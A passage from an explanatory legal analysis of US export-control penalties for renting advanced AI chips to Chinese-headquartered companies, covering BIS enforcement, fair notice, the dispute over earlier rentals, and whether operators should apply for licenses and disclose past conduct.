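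## Penalties, and the dispute over rentals made before the rule

A company that saves money by checking its customers less takes a bigger risk of a penalty. A US exporter mainly risks fines and, in the worst cases, prosecution. A foreign operator may lose more if BIS cuts off its chip supply.

### Civil and criminal penalties

BIS brings civil cases itself under the Export Control Reform Act. The maximum civil penalty per violation is $374,474, according to Compute Law Blog, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. An order of 1,000 H100s at $25,000 each is worth $25 million, so the maximum penalty for shipping it without a required license would be $50 million. BIS can also revoke a company's licenses and bar it from exporting or receiving anything subject to the EAR.

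The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases and must prove that the defendant acted willfully, meaning that they knew the conduct was unlawful. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and individuals can get up to 20 years in prison. An exporter that ignores signs of a Shenzhen tenant therefore risks a civil penalty, while managers who invent a French tenant to hide the real one could go to prison.

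Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes a "redoubled focus on enforcement" in 2025 and early 2026. In February 2026, for example, the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC that were worth roughly half that.

### Liability without fault

BIS does not have to prove fault in a civil case. A federal appeals court upheld this principle in 1993, in a case against Iran Air under an earlier export law. The principle is consistent with § 744.24, even though that section requires a license only from an exporter that knows about the forbidden use.

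BIS first has to show that the exporter needed a license, which under § 744.24 means showing that the exporter had knowledge of the forbidden use. Without that knowledge, there was no violation. An exporter that had it is liable even if it had never heard of § 744.24 or its lawyer misread the section.

Suppose a server maker knows that a Portuguese data center will rent 800 H100s to a Beijing company. An employee wrongly halves the speed listed on the data sheet, calculates 6.3 million TPP instead of 12.7 million, and approves the shipment. The server maker knew the facts that made a license necessary, so the mistake would probably not excuse it, though BIS might reduce the penalty.

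Exporters have less protection under the separate license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which applies regardless of what the exporter knows. If an exporter ships to Malaysia under the exclusion for US-headquartered companies and the recipient's ultimate parent turns out to be in Dubai, the exporter has shipped without a required license, however carefully it checked. Failing to file a required report could have the same result. BIS has posted reporting instructions for the exclusion on its website and warns that they "may change".

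An operator may be just as exposed when it changes how it uses its chips, because it is unclear whether the knowledge condition applies to such changes. If the condition does not apply, the operator is liable even if a reseller deceived it, and its careful checks can only lower the penalty.

### How records and disclosure affect a penalty

Under its penalty guidelines, BIS considers a company's compliance program, what its managers knew, how it responded to the violation and how well it cooperated. BIS also considers whether it would probably have granted a license. An operator has evidence on most of these points if it can produce records of the questions it asked a reseller, the answers it received and the quota it enforced.

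The guidelines, which BIS revised in September 2024, start with a base amount. It depends on whether the violation was egregious and whether the company disclosed it voluntarily. Suppose the Johor operator supplied 400 H100s to its reseller for a year without a license that it needed. The guidelines generally value a leased item at the value of the lease. If BIS treated the rental the same way, the transaction would be worth $8.76 million:

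| | Voluntarily disclosed | Not voluntarily disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to half the transaction's value: $4.38 million | Up to the full value: $8.76 million |
| Egregious | Up to half the legal maximum: $8.76 million | Up to the legal maximum: $17.52 million |

A disclosure generally doesn't qualify for this credit if the government has already learned of the violation from someone else and opened an inquiry. BIS also treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. It closes most voluntary disclosures with a warning letter or no action, so the amounts in the table matter mainly in serious cases.

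The July 2025 settlement with Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, shows how a customer check can fail inside a company. Cadence sold to a Chinese customer called Central South CAD Center, another name for the National University of Defense Technology, a military university that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2015. Some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and hid it from the company's export-compliance staff. A sales manager had told colleagues to use the university's name only in Chinese characters.

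Cadence pleaded guilty and agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties. BIS's civil penalty, on sales of roughly $45 million, was about $95 million before the agencies offset some payments against each other. Prosecutors gave Cadence partial credit for cooperating but none for voluntary disclosure. Asking who worked at the customer's address might have exposed the problem, as might giving sales staff a way to report what they knew. Checking the customer's English name against the Entity List would not have exposed it.

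### Sanctions on foreign companies and their governments

BIS names two sanctions for foreign persons involved in evading the November rule: Entity List designations and "temporary export prohibitions". The second presumably refers to temporary denial orders, which forbid others to supply a company with items subject to the EAR. BIS can issue one without a prior hearing if it is needed to prevent an imminent violation. An order lasts up to 180 days, and BIS can renew it.

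BIS can put a company on the Entity List without proving a violation, as it did with Megaspeed. A foreign operator could therefore lose its chip supply on evidence too weak to support a fine.

For countries that tolerate evasion, BIS lists import restrictions, new license requirements for advanced chips, and "downgrading the country's status in the U.S. export control regime". The EAR sort countries into groups that determine, among other things, which license exceptions exporters can use. A downgrade could therefore make it harder for a country's companies to buy American products unrelated to AI.

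Import restrictions would affect even more companies that had no part in the evasion. The rule's summary does not name a legal basis for these restrictions. BIS already runs investigations under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, including one on semiconductors, and these can lead to tariffs. But Section 232 is about whether imports threaten national security, so it is an awkward basis for punishing a government that fails to police rented chips. Other trade laws might serve better. BIS also does not define "tolerate", so Malaysia cannot tell whether investigating smuggling would be enough if it left rental contracts alone.

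### BIS's claims about earlier rentals

BIS can apply these sanctions to conduct after November 19, 2026. Its power to penalize companies for earlier rentals to Chinese customers is disputed. Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-center deployments in which restricted-headquarters companies had remote access.

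A sentence in the rule's background section could support such a claim. BIS writes that "at present, a license is required" to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips "for" restricted-headquarters companies, and it calls the new control "a logical extension" of existing ones. If a chip in a Malaysian company's data center is "for" the Chinese company that rents it, exporters have needed licenses for such chips since BIS introduced the headquarters test on November 17, 2023.

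BIS had used similar language in its guidance of May 31, 2026. There it first required a license to export chips "to" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, and later wrote of items "for" them. Since BIS used the two words interchangeably, "for" may have referred only to the company receiving the chips.

The same guidance allowed bona fide data-center operators to continue the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of their chips. The EAR normally prohibit these activities when a company knows that someone violated the rules in supplying the item. In *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*, Hogan Lovells therefore reads the passage as covering data centers that may have received chips without a required license. BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also applies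 to servers containing the chips.

The assurance let operators keep their machines running, but BIS did not promise to forgive any earlier violation. It ended the guidance by telling companies where to find the procedure for voluntary disclosures. It seems right to question whether the assurance is a safe harbor, as the law firm Baker McKenzie does under the heading "Safe Harbor?" in *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

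### An old control restated, or a new one

BIS's best argument is that delivering the chips is separate from renting them out. In 2009 and 2014 it told companies that computing over a network was generally not an export, but it did not say that anyone could deliver chips to a cloud provider for any customer. Suppose a Japanese operator signs a contract with a Shanghai company for 10,000 B200s and then orders exactly that number, and the Shanghai company chose the chips and paid for part of them. BIS could reasonably say that the server maker, if it knew all this, was shipping chips for the Shanghai company.

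That argument is much weaker for an ordinary cloud provider. The EAR define an end user as the person abroad who "receives and ultimately uses" an item. A company that logs in from Shanghai uses the chips but never receives them. It is also hard to argue that the operator obtained the chips for that customer if it bought them for its general business and found the customer later.

The November rule provides more evidence against BIS. BIS writes of "adding" a control and "establishing new restrictions". The 2023 headquarters test has no minimum quantity and no exception for recommender systems. If it had always covered remote users, a single H100 delivered for a Chinese company's remote use would have needed a license. Section 744.24, which starts at 758 H100s and exempts recommender systems, would then either duplicate the older control or relax it, yet BIS presents it as a way to close a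 gap.

BIS's May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies is also hard to explain under the agency's broader reading. The warning applied only where the models would have a military use, and that condition would have had little purpose if the customer's Chinese headquarters had been enough.

Others in Washington assumed that remote access was legal. The chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP credited the November rule with closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* takes the same view of the earlier controls. Neither opinion binds BIS or a court. But on the evidence, § 744.24 is a new control for ordinary cloud rentals, while chips bought to order for a particular Chinese tenant may have needed a license before the rule.

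A separate dispute concerns chips sold directly to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries after May 2025. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which by then contained the headquarters test for the most powerful chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether this had ever created a gap. Tech Times suggests the gap may have lasted 18 months, but less than 13 months passed between BIS's announcement and its clarification. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* sides with BIS and considers the 2023 requirement "fully in force" throughout.

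### What fair notice requires

Even if BIS is right about the older control, it may be unable to fine anyone for breaking it. Under US law, an agency may not penalize a company for violating a rule whose meaning the company could not reasonably have known. In the leading case, *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), an appeals court accepted the Environmental Protection Agency's reading of its own regulation on the disposal of toxic chemicals but threw out a $25,000 fine. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from its regulations and public statements.

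For rented chips, the answer depends partly on when the exporter delivered them:

| Delivery date | BIS's best claim | The company's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 17, 2023 | The operator later put the chips to a use that required a license | The headquarters test did not exist at delivery, and BIS had said that cloud computing was not an export |
| November 17, 2023, to May 12, 2025 | The chips were "for" a Chinese company | The operator received them, and BIS had not withdrawn its two opinions |
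| May 13, 2025, to May 30, 2026 | The 2023 requirement still applied | BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule that now contained the requirement |
| May 31 to November 18, 2026 | BIS had just restated the requirement | The guidance did not mention renting, and it let bona fide operators carry on |

The opinions are at most a partial defense, because BIS limited each to one company's facts. An operator that reserved a block of 5,000 chips for one Chinese company cannot claim that it ran the kind of shared cloud BIS considered in 2009. But its lawyers could point out that BIS left its general position in place for years.

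Fair notice would protect a company much better against a fine than against the loss of its supply. BIS can base an Entity List designation on future risk rather than a past violation, and it can refuse a license without finding that the applicant did anything wrong. A foreign operator with no property or business in the United States may have trouble claiming American constitutional protection at all.

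### Whether to apply and disclose the past

An operator that was already supplying significant compute to restricted-headquarters companies needs a license by February 17, 2027, to continue. To apply, it has to tell BIS what it has been doing. That business was lawful if § 744.24 is a new control, but if BIS's broader reading is right, the application may be evidence of violations going back several years. The government generally has five years to bring a case.

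The operator cannot solve this by leaving out awkward facts, because a false or misleading statement in a license application is a separate violation. BIS is also likely to ask for details, such as the lists of remote users it requires under its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China.

A license application does not count as a voluntary disclosure, which a company files separately with BIS's enforcement office. Whether to file a disclosure depends on how likely BIS is to discover the rental on its own. If the possible violation is not egregious, the highest base penalty is half the transaction's value with disclosure and the full value without it. At those maximums, disclosure has the lower expected cost when the chance of discovery is more than one half. If BIS would treat deliberate silence as egregious, the maximum without disclosure rises to twice the transaction's value, and the threshold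 falls to one quarter.

The calculation leaves out legal fees and the risk to future chip supplies, but it shows why an operator would make both filings. Applying for a license tells BIS about the rental, so *q* is close to one and the operator gains very little by not disclosing. It can file the disclosure before the application, or on the same day, to protect its claim to credit. It can also describe the earlier rentals as a *possible* violation, cite the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and state that it does not accept that it needed a license.

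An operator that cuts its Chinese customers below 12,000,000 TPP by the deadline does not have to apply, and BIS may never ask about its past. But the reduction would not cure an earlier violation, because the 2023 test has no minimum quantity. The operator's next chip supplier will also ask about its customers, and a former employee or a competitor could report it.

The exporters that supplied these operators must also decide whether to disclose. A fine is a greater risk for a US server maker that knew in 2025 that its racks were going to a Chinese tenant than for a Malaysian operator, because BIS can collect from the server maker. If the operator's application names the server maker and BIS opens an inquiry, the server maker may also lose the chance to get credit for voluntary disclosure.

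BIS could remove most of the dilemma by promising not to penalize operators for earlier rentals that they report honestly in their applications. Companies can ask for this through a trade association, without identifying themselves, until comments close on January 19, 2027. The licensing deadline is 29 days later, so an operator that waits for BIS's answer before applying will probably not have a license in time.
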